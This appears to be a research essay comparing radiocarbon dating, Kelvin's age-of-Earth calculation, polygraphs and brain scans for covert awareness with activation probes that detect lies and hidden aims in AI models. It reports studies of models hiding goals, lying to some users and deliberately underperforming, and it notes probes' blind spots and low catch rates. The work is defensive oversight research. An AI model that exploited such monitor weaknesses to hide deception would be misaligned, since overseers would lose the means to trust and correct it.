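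About ten years later, better equipment made the mismatch hard to ignore. Libby said in a lecture published by the Lindau Nobel Mediatheque that Egypt's First Dynasty was dating to about 4,300 years ago, while historians expected about 4,800. He read the historians' evidence and wasn't impressed. Armstrong Institute's *The Curious Conflict Between Radiocarbon Dating and Early Egyptian Chronology* quotes a 1976 article in which Ronald Long wrote that Libby decided in 1963 that the historical dates for events 5,000 years ago were wrong by about five centuries.

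#### Counting tree rings

By then physicists already had reason to doubt the assumption about A₀. Reimer (2021), in *Evolution of Radiocarbon Calibration*, credits Hessel de Vries with the first convincing evidence. In 1958 de Vries used tree rings of known age to show that atmospheric radiocarbon had varied by up to 1% over the previous 400 years. By the formula above, a 1% error in A₀ shifts a date by about 80 years.

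Checking the Egyptian dates required much older wood. Bristlecone pines in California's White Mountains can live for nearly 5,000 years, and trees that died thousands of years ago still lie on the ground there. Wesley Ferguson matched the patterns of thick and thin rings in living and dead trees to build a continuous count that eventually reached back about 8,000 years. Hans Suess measured the radiocarbon in the wood and found that radiocarbon dates for wood around 5,000 years old were 500 to 800 years too young. When Libby applied the correction to his First Dynasty date of 4,300 years, he got 4,800, the figure historians had given him.

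Ferguson's team used radiocarbon to estimate where in the sequence a fallen log belonged, which could have made the check circular. But they used the estimate only to decide where to start looking. The log's rings then had to match the sequence year by year, and an error in the radiocarbon date couldn't produce such a match. Californian pines could be used to correct Egyptian dates because winds mix the atmosphere quickly, and Libby's group had found the same concentration of radiocarbon in living things all over the world to within about 1%.

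There was also a physical explanation. The Earth's magnetic field deflects cosmic rays, so a weaker field in the past would have let in more of them and produced more radiocarbon. Samples from that time began with more radiocarbon than Libby had assumed, so they looked too young. About 6% more is enough to make a sample look 500 years too young. Walter Elsasser and colleagues had suggested looking for such deviations before anyone had measured them.

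#### The argument over the wiggles

Experts in radiocarbon then disagreed about the correction itself. Suess's curve had many small wiggles, and his explanation that he had drawn it with "cosmic schwung" did not reassure people. In 1975 the statistician Malcolm Clark found from the available data that the wiggles had no statistical justification, and that laboratories' results for the same tree rings differed by more than their stated errors allowed. Reimer reports that participants at a 1976 conference failed to agree on any curve, and that archaeologists began to doubt the whole method.

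Suess was right about the wiggles. From 1979, more precise measurements on German and Irish oak showed them clearly, and they turned out to reflect changes in the Sun. Clark's analysis had a reasonable basis too, since he said only that his method would find wiggles that measurement error didn't hide. The radiocarbon community first agreed on an official curve in 1985, 36 years after Arnold and Libby's test. Even the ring counts later needed correcting, after researchers found in the 1990s that one of the German oak sequences was missing 41 years.

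### Older than the pyramids

The correction that vindicated the Egyptologists undermined the dates that archaeologists had given to sites in prehistoric Europe. With no written records to work from, leading figures such as Oscar Montelius and Gordon Childe assumed that skills such as metalworking and building in stone had spread from Egypt and the Near East, and they dated European sites by comparing finds there with objects from further east. Stuart Piggott, for example, compared finds from southern England with ones from Mycenae in Greece, and so put the main phase of Stonehenge at about 1450 BC.

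*The Tree-Ring Calibration of Radiocarbon* (Renfrew, 1970) reports that the first radiocarbon dates for Neolithic Europe were about a thousand years earlier than the established dates. Most archaeologists had accepted this by the time tree-ring calibration moved the dates back several more centuries. *Carbon 14 and the Prehistory of Europe*, in Scientific American, estimated that the early radiocarbon dates were off by up to 700 years.

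The archaeologist Colin Renfrew saw that the old dates remained sound within the Aegean and between the Aegean and Egypt, where the links between objects were reliable. But the new radiocarbon dates moved the prehistory of the Balkans and western Europe back by almost a thousand years. In *A chronology based on radiocarbon dates*, Renfrew says that the great stone tombs of north-western Europe began at least a thousand years before the pyramids that had supposedly inspired them. Copper-working in the Balkans was also older than any then known in the Aegean.

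Some colleagues found this shocking. Renfrew recalls in *Carbon dating pushed back the timeline* that the editor of *Antiquity* thought his paper on Stonehenge and Mycenae too speculative, so he published it elsewhere. According to *At the beginnings of the funerary Megalithism in Iberia*, a few specialists had doubted the eastern origin of the tombs long before radiocarbon dating, but theirs was a minority view until the 1960s. Recent work places the first megaliths in Brittany, between 5000 and 4500 BC.

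The same correction brought radiocarbon dates closer to the Egyptologists' dates and moved them further from the prehistorians', which is strong evidence that nobody had tuned the method to please either group. The Egyptologists had worked from lists of kings and the lengths of their reigns, whereas the prehistorians' dates depended on an assumption about how culture spreads. If Libby had calibrated his method on Piggott's date for Stonehenge, he would have built the prehistorians' mistake into it, just as a probe can reproduce the mistakes of the people who label its examples.

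Egyptian chronology now uses both radiocarbon dates and written records. *The Minoan Thera eruption predates Pharaoh Ahmose* describes a large project in the 1980s and 1990s that radiocarbon-dated material from pyramids and tombs. The results were scattered and, on average, older than historians' dates. Later researchers removed outliers and used short-lived plants, since timber can be much older than the building it ends up in. In 2025 *Resolution of the High versus Low debate* combined 48 new radiocarbon dates with older ones and with written records of reigns. The combined evidence ruled out the later of Egyptologists' two rival chronologies for the Old and Middle Kingdoms, which differed by up to a century.

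### Kelvin and the age of the Earth

Physicists also used a calculation to contradict geologists, and this time the physicists were wrong. In 1862 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, worked out how long the Earth had been cooling. He treated it as a solid ball that began at the temperature of molten rock and lost heat only by conduction. In that case the rate at which temperature rises with depth near the surface, G, falls as time passes:

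G = V/√(πκt), so t = V²/(πκG²)

Here V is the starting temperature, about 7,000°F above the surface's, and κ measures how readily rock conducts heat, about 400 square feet a year. Miners found that the temperature rose by about 1°F for every 50 feet of depth. These numbers give an age of 98 million years. Kelvin allowed a range of 20 to 400 million, and by 1897 he had narrowed it to 20 to 40 million.

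Geologists thought the rocks needed more time than Kelvin allowed. In 1859 Charles Darwin had roughly estimated that erosion of a single English valley, the Weald, took 300 million years, though he later withdrew the figure. Geologists couldn't find a mistake in Kelvin's physics, and many settled for about 100 million years. They resisted again when he cut the figure further.

In 1895 John Perry, an engineer who had once been Kelvin's assistant, found the weak point in Kelvin's argument. If the Earth cooled only by conduction, then after 98 million years almost all the lost heat would have come from about the outer 200 kilometres. Perry argued that heat might move much more easily in the deep interior, for instance if the material there could flow. The interior would then keep supplying heat to the surface layers, and the temperature could still rise steeply with depth after 2 or 3 billion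 years.

If the Earth's whole interior shares its heat, it cools by 3κG/R a year, where R is the Earth's radius of 20.9 million feet. With Kelvin's own numbers, that is about 1,150°F in a billion years, so a planet that began at 7,000°F could easily have kept up today's heat flow for that long.

Radioactivity later provided an independent clock, because uranium decays into lead at a steady rate. In 1907 Bertram Boltwood used it to date minerals at between 410 million and 2.2 billion years old, and in 1956 Clair Patterson put the age of the Earth at 4.55 billion years. Kelvin's main error was the one Perry identified, although people often blame his ignorance of the heat that radioactivity produces. Adding that heat to his model changes the answer very little, since only the heat produced near the surface has time to escape.

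Other methods did support Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age. He had calculated that the Sun had probably shone for less than 100 million years. But that calculation also assumed that physicists knew every important source of heat, so both estimates could easily be wrong together. In 1899 John Joly estimated from the salt in the oceans that they were 80–90 million years old. His method was independent of Kelvin's, but it was also wrong, because salt leaves the sea as well as entering it. Agreement between methods is therefore weaker evidence when nobody has tested any of them on a known case.

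### Which of these checks a readout can pass

The table compares the methods of Libby and Kelvin with two kinds of probe.

| | Radiocarbon | Kelvin's calculation | Probe for wrong doses | Probe for hidden aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known cases like the disputed one | Tree rings | None | Past doses with blood levels | Only artificial ones |
| Explanation of its errors | Magnetic field, Sun | Supplied by Perry | Partial | Partial |
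| Independent method | Ring counts, Egyptian records | None that worked | Blood levels, patients' outcomes | Logs, for claims about actions |
| Experiments on the object | No | No | Yes, on the model | Yes, on the model |
| One calibration for all cases | Nearly | No calibration | No | No |

Samples of known age helped test radiocarbon dating only once they were as old as the disputed samples and the measurements were precise enough. For samples older than the tree-ring record, Libby said scientists could only report "radiocarbon dates" and hope for a way to calibrate them later. For new drugs, a hospital could likewise report the probe's score as a score, not as a chance of error. It should also keep the raw scores so that it can calibrate them later, just as Libby could recalculate his old measurements once the calibration curve was available.

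Engineers can explain some of a probe's errors. For example, averaging over a very long prompt dilutes the signal, and that explanation led to a better design. They have only an untested guess about others, such as the failure of Mishra and colleagues' probes on Indian exam questions, so nobody can confidently predict where else that failure will occur.

When a probe's reading concerns a dose, a blood test can check it independently, as tree rings can check radiocarbon dates. Hidden aims have no such independent check, and instruments meant to measure human mental states have mostly lacked one too. A second probe is a weaker check because its errors tend to overlap with the first one's.

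Readouts have one large advantage over all the historical cases, which is that an engineer can alter a model's activations and run it again as often as she likes. Galileo couldn't move Jupiter's moons, and Libby couldn't change the ancient atmosphere. But Libby's successors could use one forest to calibrate radiocarbon dates for the whole northern hemisphere, because the air mixes and carbon decays at the same rate everywhere. Probes have no comparable constant, so a calibration for one subject or model may not hold for another. Researchers also had decades to agree on a radiocarbon curve, while developers replace their models within months.

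These cases are a poor guide to how often new instruments are right when they contradict experts, because people remember the dramatic ones. Suppose 100 new instruments contradicted the experts and 20 were right. If historians wrote about 15 of those 20 and only 5 of the other 80, the instrument would be right in three quarters of the cases they wrote about.

Hindsight also makes the warning signs look clearer than they were. In the 1860s an outsider with Franklin's list would probably have sided with Kelvin, who had a well-supported theory of heat, measurements from real mines and a second calculation that gave a similar answer. The geologists had rough guesses about erosion. But Kelvin had no cooling planet of known age on which to test his method.

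## Lie detectors and brain scans against expert judgment

People who infer mental states from signals inside the body have usually been in Kelvin's position, with few known cases on which to test their methods. Two of their instruments resemble activation readouts more closely than any thermometer does: the polygraph, which examiners use to detect lies, and the brain scans that doctors use to look for awareness in patients who don't respond at the bedside.

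### What a polygraph measures

A polygraph records a person's breathing, sweating, heart rate and blood pressure while an examiner asks questions. No pattern in these signals is unique to lying, so in the most common type of test the examiner compares reactions to two kinds of question. A relevant question concerns the matter under investigation, such as "Did you take the file home yesterday?" A comparison question is vaguer and meant to cause discomfort, such as "Have you ever betrayed someone who trusted you?" In theory, someone who took the file reacts more strongly to the question about the file, while an innocent person worries more about the comparison question.

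But an innocent person may also fear the relevant question, because he could lose his job over a wrong result. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by a committee of US scientists, cites evidence that truthful people may react like liars if others already think they are guilty or if they belong to a stigmatised group. The committee found no serious attempt to establish construct validity, meaning whether the readings track deception or just fear.

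The National Research Council committee drew its accuracy figures from 57 polygraph studies. All of them concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes in which the volunteers had little to lose, and most of the relevant research was too weak to have won funding from the main US science agencies. The median AUROC across 52 sets of laboratory results was 0.86. Unaided people do little better than guessing, so the polygraph does pick up a real signal, but the committee concluded that its accuracy in actual investigations was almost certainly lower. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes had a median AUROC of 0.91 on models with hidden goals, not far above the polygraph's 0.86, and researchers had set up those lies too.

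In 1975 a polygraph examiner told the Minnesota legislature that he had given more than 20,000 tests and had "never been shown to have made a mistake", according to Center for Inquiry (2005). This may well be true, because police usually use the polygraph when other evidence is weak, so mistakes rarely come to light. Suppose an examiner tests 100 guilty and 100 innocent suspects and gets 80 right in each group. Of the 80 guilty suspects who fail, 40 confess, and the police never solve any of the other cases. The examiner has made 40 mistakes, but his record on confirmed cases is 40 right and none wrong. A probe's record would look just as good if an auditor investigated only the models it flagged and counted only those whose hidden aim she could confirm.

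### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

US agencies wanted to use the polygraph to screen staff as well as investigate known incidents. The committee calculated the results if 10 of 10,000 employees were spies and the test had an AUROC of 0.90, which is higher than the evidence supports. The last two rows follow from its figures.

| | Threshold set to catch most spies | Threshold set to limit false alarms |
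|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Share of failures who are spies | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Share of passes who are spies | 0.02% | 0.08% |

With the threshold that limits false alarms, the test classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but passing everybody would be correct for 99.9% of them. A failure at that threshold is fairly strong evidence that someone is a spy, with a likelihood ratio of about 51, compared with 5 at the other threshold. Spies are so rare, though, that about 19 in 20 of the people who fail are loyal.

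A pass at that threshold only lowers the chance that someone is a spy from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,250. The committee was particularly concerned that security officials would relax other precautions for people who had passed. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests while spying for Moscow. People can also alter every response the machine records, and spies have the strongest reason to learn how.

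The committee concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate to rely on for screening. If an agency used it anyway, a failed test should lead to a detailed investigation, not to action against the employee. Doctors also screen with crude tests, but they can usually follow a positive result with a more accurate test, and no such test existed for lying. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* reports that the department, which runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories, later cut its screening programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500.

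The CIA, the FBI and other US agencies still give polygraph tests to applicants and staff, although federal law has barred most private employers from doing so since 1988. Invention & Technology's *The Truth About The Lie Detector* describes the polygraph as widely used in the United States and almost unknown in Europe. One reason it is still used is that people confess during the test. But the National Research Council found no evidence that people confess more readily to a real polygraph than to a fake one they believe is real. An AI model might likewise behave better if told about a probe, but that wouldn't show that the probe was accurate.

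### How often doctors miss awareness

Doctors who examine patients with severe brain injuries have more evidence than people who judge whether a stranger is lying. Patients in a vegetative state, also called unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, open their eyes and have periods of sleep and waking, but show only reflexes. Patients in a minimally conscious state show inconsistent but reproducible signs of awareness, such as following a mirror with their eyes. The diagnosis affects decisions about pain relief and whether to withdraw life support.

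Schnakers, Vanhaudenhuyse and colleagues (2009), in *Diagnostic accuracy of the vegetative and minimally conscious state*, measured how often Belgian clinical teams misdiagnosed patients. They compared each team's opinion of a patient with the result of the Coma Recovery Scale–Revised, a structured examination that counts a response only if the patient repeats it. Of the 44 patients whose teams unanimously considered them vegetative, 18 (41%) showed signs of awareness on the scale, most commonly purposeful eye movement. Team members disagreed about another 18 patients, 16 of whom showed signs of awareness.

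The examiners knew the team's diagnosis, which may have made them readier to see signs it had missed. But they examined each patient only once, so they probably missed some signs themselves. Kondziella, Bender and colleagues (2020), in *European Academy of Neurology guideline on the diagnosis of coma*, cite a study of 123 patients in which a single examination misdiagnosed 36% and a series of five misdiagnosed 5%. Much of the experts' error therefore came from how they examined patients, and more careful, repeated examinations could reduce it without a scanner. An overseer whose expert disagrees with a readout could similarly ask him to repeat his assessment in a structured way before she concludes that the readout detected something he can't.

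### Imagining a game of tennis

A bedside examination depends on movement, so even a perfect one can't detect awareness in a patient who can't move. In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues looked for awareness in a young woman whom doctors had diagnosed as vegetative after a traffic accident. They put her in an fMRI scanner, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen, and repeatedly asked her to imagine playing tennis for 30 seconds and then rest. In other sessions they asked her to imagine walking through the rooms of her house. The two tasks produced different patterns of brain activity, and both patterns matched those of healthy volunteers.

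Two groups of critics objected that the words "tennis" and "house" might have triggered the activity automatically. Owen's team answered with further data in *Response to Comments on "Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State"* (2007) and argued that awareness was still the simplest explanation. Their case is strong, mainly because the activity lasted the full 30 seconds of each task, whereas a word alone would be expected to cause only a brief response.

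Martin Monti and colleagues followed this up in 2010 with 54 patients, five of whom could do the imagery tasks. Bedside testing found signs of awareness in only three of the five. *Consensus on covert awareness* (Schnakers, Overbeek and colleagues, 2025) recounts that one patient answered yes-or-no questions about his life by imagining tennis for one answer and the house for the other. He got five of six right, and the scan showed no clear response to the sixth. Someone guessing would get five in a row right about 3% of the time. This is better evidence than the match with healthy volunteers, because the patient's family could confirm the answers without knowing anything about brain scans.

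#### An EEG result that didn't hold up

Scanners are expensive and patients have to travel to them. EEG, which records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, works at the bedside. In 2011 Damian Cruse and colleagues used it while asking 16 vegetative patients to imagine either squeezing their right hand or wiggling their toes. They trained a classifier to tell from the recordings which movement a patient was imagining, much as engineers train a probe on activations. It succeeded for three patients, with an accuracy of 61–78% according to *A Feasibility Study of an Improved Procedure for Using EEG*. MDedge reports that it also succeeded for nine of 12 healthy volunteers.

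In *Reanalysis of "Bedside detection of awareness in the vegetative state"*, Goldfine, Bardin and colleagues re-examined the original recordings and challenged the statistics. Their *Webappendix* explains that the requests came in blocks of only "hand" or only "toe" trials. A patient's EEG can drift over a few minutes, for example because he becomes drowsy or tenses a muscle. Trials within a block then resemble one another whether or not he is imagining anything, so they aren't independent evidence.

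Suppose a classifier gets 61 of 100 trials right. If the trials are independent, guessing would do at least that well only about 2% of the time. But if the trials come in ten blocks, and the classifier gets each block either all right or all wrong, the result is more like 6 out of 10, which guessing would match or beat 38% of the time.

Goldfine and colleagues did their own analysis without the disputed assumptions, and it didn't support the three positive results. Goldfine told IEEE Spectrum's *Refuted* that the method was "invalid for their patient data". Tests on healthy volunteers had succeeded without exposing the problem because injured patients' recordings behave differently. Engineers can make the same mistake when they test a probe on many tokens from a few transcripts.

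### What a scan can and cannot rule out

*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study so far and combined results from six centres that had collected data between 2006 and 2023. It included 353 adults who had a structured bedside examination and an fMRI or EEG test within a week of each other. The bedside examiners didn't know the test results.

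| | No visible response to commands | Visible response to commands |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 241 | 112 |
| Responded on fMRI or EEG | 60 (25%) | 43 (38%) |
| Showed no response on either | 181 (75%) | 69 (62%) |

Of the 60 patients, 32 had shown other signs of awareness at the bedside, such as following an object with their eyes. Among the 140 patients diagnosed as in a coma or vegetative state, 28 responded, or 20%. *Can she hear me?* puts the rate at up to one in four for vegetative patients, but that figure also includes patients who had shown signs of awareness at the bedside.

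A negative scan is weak evidence. The 112 people in the second column could follow commands or speak intelligibly in front of an examiner, but 62% of them showed no response on fMRI or EEG. A patient has to hear the instruction, understand it, remember it and keep up the mental effort for minutes, and an aware patient can fail at any of these. Even in healthy volunteers, the centres' methods detected a response in 70–100%, depending on the study.

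A positive result is harder to produce by accident, because the brain activity has to follow the instructions over several minutes. How much harder depends on the false-positive rate, which nobody has been able to measure, since there is no group of patients whom researchers know to be unaware. The 25% figure does put some limits on it. Let a be the share of the 241 patients who can follow commands, f the false-positive rate, and assume that the tests detect such patients 38% of the time, as they did when the response was visible. Then

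0.25 = 0.38a + f(1 − a)

| Assumed false-positive rate | Patients who can follow commands | Share of positive results that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65% | 100% |
| 5% | 60% | 92% |
| 10% | 52% | 81% |
| 20% | 27% | 41% |

Bodien and colleagues give reasons to think the false-positive rate is low, such as strict statistical cut-offs and automated analysis. But they counted a patient as responding if either method was positive, and two independent tests that each have a 5% false-positive rate have a combined rate of nearly 10%. With a rate of 5%, a positive result would raise a 50% chance of awareness to 88%, while a negative result would lower it only to 39%.

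Agreement between fMRI and EEG was very low. Kappa, which is 0 when two tests agree only as often as chance and 1 when they always agree, was 0.02–0.04. Some of this is expected, because two tests that each miss most aware patients will rarely catch the same ones. If 60% of patients were aware, and each test independently caught 30% of them with a 5% false-positive rate, kappa would be only about 0.09. The measured values were lower still. Bodien and colleagues suggest that patients' awareness may fluctuate between tests, or that the two methods measure different things. The share of unresponsive patients with a positive result ranged from 2% at one centre to 45% at another, so the 25% partly reflects who was tested and how.

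Patients' later recovery gives the scans some independent support. Bodien and colleagues cite earlier studies in which patients with positive results recovered faster and were doing better a year after the injury. The scans evidently track a real difference between patients, which could be awareness or milder brain damage.

### Taking the highest level that any method shows

Kondziella and colleagues based a rule in the European guideline on this difference between positive and negative results. Doctors should assess a patient by bedside examination, EEG and brain imaging where feasible, and diagnose the highest level of consciousness that any of the three reveals. If a patient shows only reflexes at the bedside and nothing on EEG but follows commands in the scanner, doctors should treat her as conscious.

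One example is a 27-year-old woman who had a brain haemorrhage. Six bedside examinations found only reflexes, but a PET scan showed preserved metabolism in much of one side of her brain, and a test combining magnetic stimulation with EEG suggested some consciousness. A year after the haemorrhage, she showed signs of awareness at the bedside. The tests may have been right from the start, or she may have recovered after they were done.

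The rule makes sense if false positives are rare and missing a conscious patient is much worse than wrongly treating an unconscious one as aware. It becomes riskier as doctors add tests. With three independent tests, each with a 5% false-positive rate, about 14% of unaware patients would get at least one positive result. Kondziella and colleagues say that an unresponsive patient who follows commands during fMRI should count as conscious, not as a "false positive". That is reasonable when the evidence of command-following is sound. But the dispute over Cruse's EEG study was about whether patients had followed commands, and a rule that overrides the bedside examination can't reveal when a test has wrongly detected command-following.

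Overseers should check that the same conditions hold before applying the rule to AI models. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe typically missed most lies about hidden goals at a 2% false-positive rate, so a flag from it deserves more weight than the absence of one. But if overseers used ten such probes with independent errors and treated a single flag as a sign of lying, they would wrongly flag about 18% of honest denials.

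Other bodies had much the same evidence but give the instruments less weight in their guidelines. *The importance of instrumental assessment in disorders of consciousness* compares the European rule with two of these guidelines. The American guideline weakly recommends imaging and EEG when the bedside findings are ambiguous. The Royal College of Physicians' guideline keeps imaging and EEG out of routine use in the UK unless the result would change how doctors treat the patient.

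More recent guidance has mostly dealt with narrower questions. *The Neurological Rehabilitation of Adults With Coma and Disorders of Consciousness* (2023), a set of German recommendations, cites the European guideline and still puts misdiagnosis in routine practice at about 40%. *A consensus conference on care pathways for individuals with post-anoxic disorder* (Estraneo, Magliacano and colleagues) describes an Italian effort to agree on diagnosis and prognosis for patients whose brains have been deprived of oxygen. The 2025 consensus study surveyed 96 experts from around the world, and only 28% of them used tasks such as asking patients to imagine playing tennis when making diagnoses. Bodien and colleagues point out that few hospitals have the staff and equipment for such tasks.

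### When brain activity supports a mental state

The tennis experiment and the polygraph both rely on inferring a state of mind from a bodily signal. Neuroscientists call this reverse inference when the signal is activity in part of the brain. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, points out that it isn't logically valid. Even if fear always activates region R, activity in R doesn't prove that someone is afraid, because other states may activate R too. The activity can still be evidence of fear, with a likelihood ratio of P(activity | fear) / P(activity | no fear). This ratio is large only if R is selective, meaning it is rarely active without fear.

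Poldrack estimated the ratio for Broca's area, which textbooks associate with language, from a database of published brain-imaging experiments. The area was active in 166 of 869 comparisons involving language (19%) and in 199 of 2,353 others (8%). The ratio of these two rates is about 2.3, so if there was a 50% chance that somebody was using language, seeing activity there raises it to only 69%.

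In 2011 *The New York Times* published an article claiming that people literally love their iPhones, on the grounds that seeing or hearing one activated the insular cortex. Poldrack replied, in a letter that 44 other neuroscientists signed, that this region is active in up to a third of all imaging studies, and that studies of decision-making link it more often with negative emotions than with positive ones. If a region is active a third of the time anyway, its activation can multiply the odds of love by at most about 3, even if love always activates it.

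The region that Owen's patient activated when she imagined playing tennis isn't very selective either, since people also use it to plan real movements. But the inference that she was aware is much stronger than the one about iPhones, because the experimenters told her when to start and stop, and a second instruction produced a different pattern. An unaware brain might well show activity in that region, but it is unlikely to do so repeatedly on request, for 30 seconds at a time.

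Simply reading a deception probe's score off a transcript is more like the Broca's area case than the tennis task. The probe's measured selectivity also depends on which kinds of text researchers tested it on. A probe may rarely flag ordinary honest answers but often flag fiction, role-play or honest discussion of lying. If the test set contains few examples of those last three, the false-positive rate will look lower than it is in use. An auditor can borrow the logic of the tennis task by changing what the model has reason to hide, in an order she chooses in advance, and checking that the score changes accordingly. The Bird Labs model's denials were a test of this kind, because the same words were a lie to enterprise customers and true for everyone else.

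### Copying, rerunning and altering a model

Nobody can repeat a polygraph test on the same person under the same conditions, because the person remembers the first test. Doctors can't return a patient to exactly the same state either, but an engineer can do this with a model by restarting it.

She can also create the comparison group that is missing for brain scans by counting false alarms on a model whose denial is known to be true, as Hollinsworth and colleagues did. But researchers lack a set of models that developed secret aims on their own. Genuine cases are easier to find among patients, since 112 people in Bodien and colleagues' study had visibly followed commands or spoken intelligibly.

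The disagreement about what the signals mean is much deeper for AI models. A healthy volunteer can leave the scanner and confirm that she imagined playing tennis, and the patient has the same kind of brain. A model's report can't confirm what a signal means when the dispute is about whether the model is lying, and researchers haven't agreed on what would count as a belief or an intention to deceive in a model. Even doctors, who knew what they were looking for, had used 25 labels for covert awareness before the 2025 study settled on a preferred term.

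If a probe responds to both lying and role-play, rerunning the model won't show which one produced a high score. Ten thousand runs will give a very precise average, but the engineer and the auditor can still disagree about whether the model lied or was playing a liar.

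## What an overseer should do while the disagreement stands

An engineer and an auditor can argue for months about whether a model lied, but somebody has to decide in the meantime whether to keep using it. The hospital has even less time, because its patient needs an antibiotic today. The overseer can act sensibly before anyone knows who is right if she judges how likely the dose is to be wrong separately from deciding whether to stop it. She can estimate that likelihood from the track records of the probe and the pharmacist. How high it has to be before she stops the dose depends on how much harm would come from stopping a correct dose or allowing a wrong one.

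### The action threshold

Let p be the chance that the dose is wrong. Let C₁ be the cost of a needless intervention, such as delaying a correct dose while somebody rechecks it, and C₂ the cost of a missed error. If the overseer holds the dose back, her expected loss is (1 − p)C₁. If she releases it, her expected loss is pC₂. Holding it back is better when

pC₂ > (1 − p)C₁, or p > C₁/(C₁ + C₂)

If a missed error is ten times as bad as a needless delay, the overseer should hold the dose whenever the chance of error is above 1/11, or about 9%. On the hospital's figures, that chance is 35% if the probe and the pharmacist err independently, 22% if they tend to miss the same errors, and 6% if the subject is also outside the probe's training data. She should therefore hold the dose in the first two cases and release it in the third. At 22% the dose is probably right, but she should still hold it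 because a missed error would be so much worse than a delay.

Doctors use the same rule to decide when to treat a disease they haven't confirmed. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives Pauker and Kassirer's threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. H corresponds to C₁ and B to C₂.

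C₂ is a net figure, so the hospital should include in it only the harm that holding the dose back would prevent. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* gives an example in which an undetected disease has a harm of 95, a treated one 15 and an unneeded intervention 5. Treatment prevents 80 of the 95, so the threshold is 5/(5 + 80), or 5.9%.

Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting the same outcome in both the probability and the severity. Suppose one wrong dose in ten harms the patient, and that harm is 100 times as bad as a delay. The overseer can multiply a 22% chance of a wrong dose by an average severity of 10, or a 2.2% chance of harm by a severity of 100. Both give 2.2. If she multiplies 2.2% by 10, she has allowed for the harmless errors twice, and she will release a dose she should have stopped.

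The threshold also depends on the patient and the intervention. If the patient has sepsis and a delay is as dangerous as a wrong dose, the threshold rises to 50%. If an intervention prevents the harm just as well but its downside is only a hundredth as bad as a missed error, the threshold is about 1%. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) recommends two thresholds for a probe that predicts when an AI agent is about to leak information. Crossing the lower one sends the agent's next step to a reviewer, and crossing the higher one, which should happen rarely, halts the agent.

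### Raising an alarm and clearing a system

A readout can be good enough to raise an alarm when an expert is satisfied, but not good enough to clear a system that an expert suspects. The hospital's threshold is odds of 1 to 10 that a dose is wrong. If the pharmacist approves the dose, those odds are 30 to 873, or about 1 to 29, and a flag with a likelihood ratio of 2.9 is enough to reach the threshold. If the pharmacist objects instead, the odds are 70 to 27, and the absence of a flag would have to be 26 times as likely for a right answer as for a wrong one to bring them below the threshold.

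If the probe's errors are independent of the pharmacist's, the probe is only about five times as likely to leave a right answer unflagged as a wrong one, so the dose he objected to still has a 35% chance of being wrong. If they tend to miss the same errors, the chance is 7%, which is barely low enough for the overseer to release the dose. But the 7% is based on the probe missing only 2 of the 70 wrong answers the pharmacist caught. With so few cases, the probe's true miss rate could be close to 10%, which would raise the chance of error to about 21%.

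Clearing a model is harder still. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe caught a median of 40% of the lies about hidden goals at a 2% false-positive rate. If an auditor thinks there is a 2% chance that a denial is a lie, a flag raises that to 29%. If she starts at 50%, the absence of a flag lowers it only to 38%. To lower it below 9%, the probe would have to catch at least 90% of such lies. It caught 94% of the Bird Labs model's lies but only 5% of those from the model that did badly at maths on purpose. Nobody can say which of these models one with an unknown goal would resemble.

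The consequences differ too. A false alarm leads to further checks, which may expose it, whereas a false clearance usually ends the checking.

The asymmetry depends on the error rates, so different rates can reverse it. Suppose a probe flags 99% of wrong doses but also 40% of right ones, and its errors are independent of the pharmacist's. The absence of a flag could then be strong enough evidence to overrule his objection to a dose, but a flag, with a likelihood ratio of about 2.5, couldn't justify blocking a dose he had approved. When the evidence can't support any threshold, Gao recommends that the alarm abstain and that operators rely on other protections, such as giving the AI agent only the permissions it needs.

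### Choosing the next test

A further test is worth ordering only if one of its possible results would change what the overseer does. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a primer for doctors, gives the example of a patient with typical angina, who has a 90% chance of coronary artery disease. An abnormal exercise test raises the chance to 98% and a normal one lowers it to 76%. Most doctors would start treatment even at 76%, so neither result would change the decision.

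The hospital's overseer is already holding the dose back, so only a reassuring result could change her decision. The hospital's records contain 56 past answers that the pharmacist approved and the probe flagged, and 12 of them were wrong. If a needless delay counts as 1 unit of harm and a missed error as 10, holding all 56 back causes 44 units of harm and releasing them all causes 120.

Suppose the hospital shows those 56 answers to another pharmacist, who doesn't know about the flag or the earlier approval. He objects to 8 of the 12 wrong doses and 1 of the 44 right ones. Of the 47 doses he approves, 4 are wrong (8.5%), just below the threshold. Releasing those 47 adds a loss of 40 from missed errors, and his mistaken objection adds 1. The total is 41, compared with 44 if the overseer held back all 56, which reduces the loss by about 0.05 per dispute. If he had caught only 7 of the wrong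 doses, 10.4% of those he approved would be wrong. The overseer would then hold back all 56 regardless of his verdict, although he might still suggest a better dose.

The table compares this with other tests, using invented error rates.

| Next test | Wrong doses caught (of 12) | Right doses rejected (of 44) | Chance of error after a reassuring result | Saving per dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second pharmacist, not shown the flag or approval | 8 | 1 | 8.5% | 0.05 |
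| Second pharmacist, shown the approval | 6 | 1 | 12% | 0 |
| Probe trained on measured blood levels | 7 | 4 | 11% | 0 |
| Blood level after a cautious first dose | 11 | 2 | 2.3% | 0.57 |

According to UCLA Health's *Want a second opinion?*, researchers found that knowing the first diagnosis can sway pathologists who give second opinions, and even make them less accurate. The rule of disagreement, which sends a disputed case to another physician, therefore works best if that physician judges the case before hearing about the dispute.

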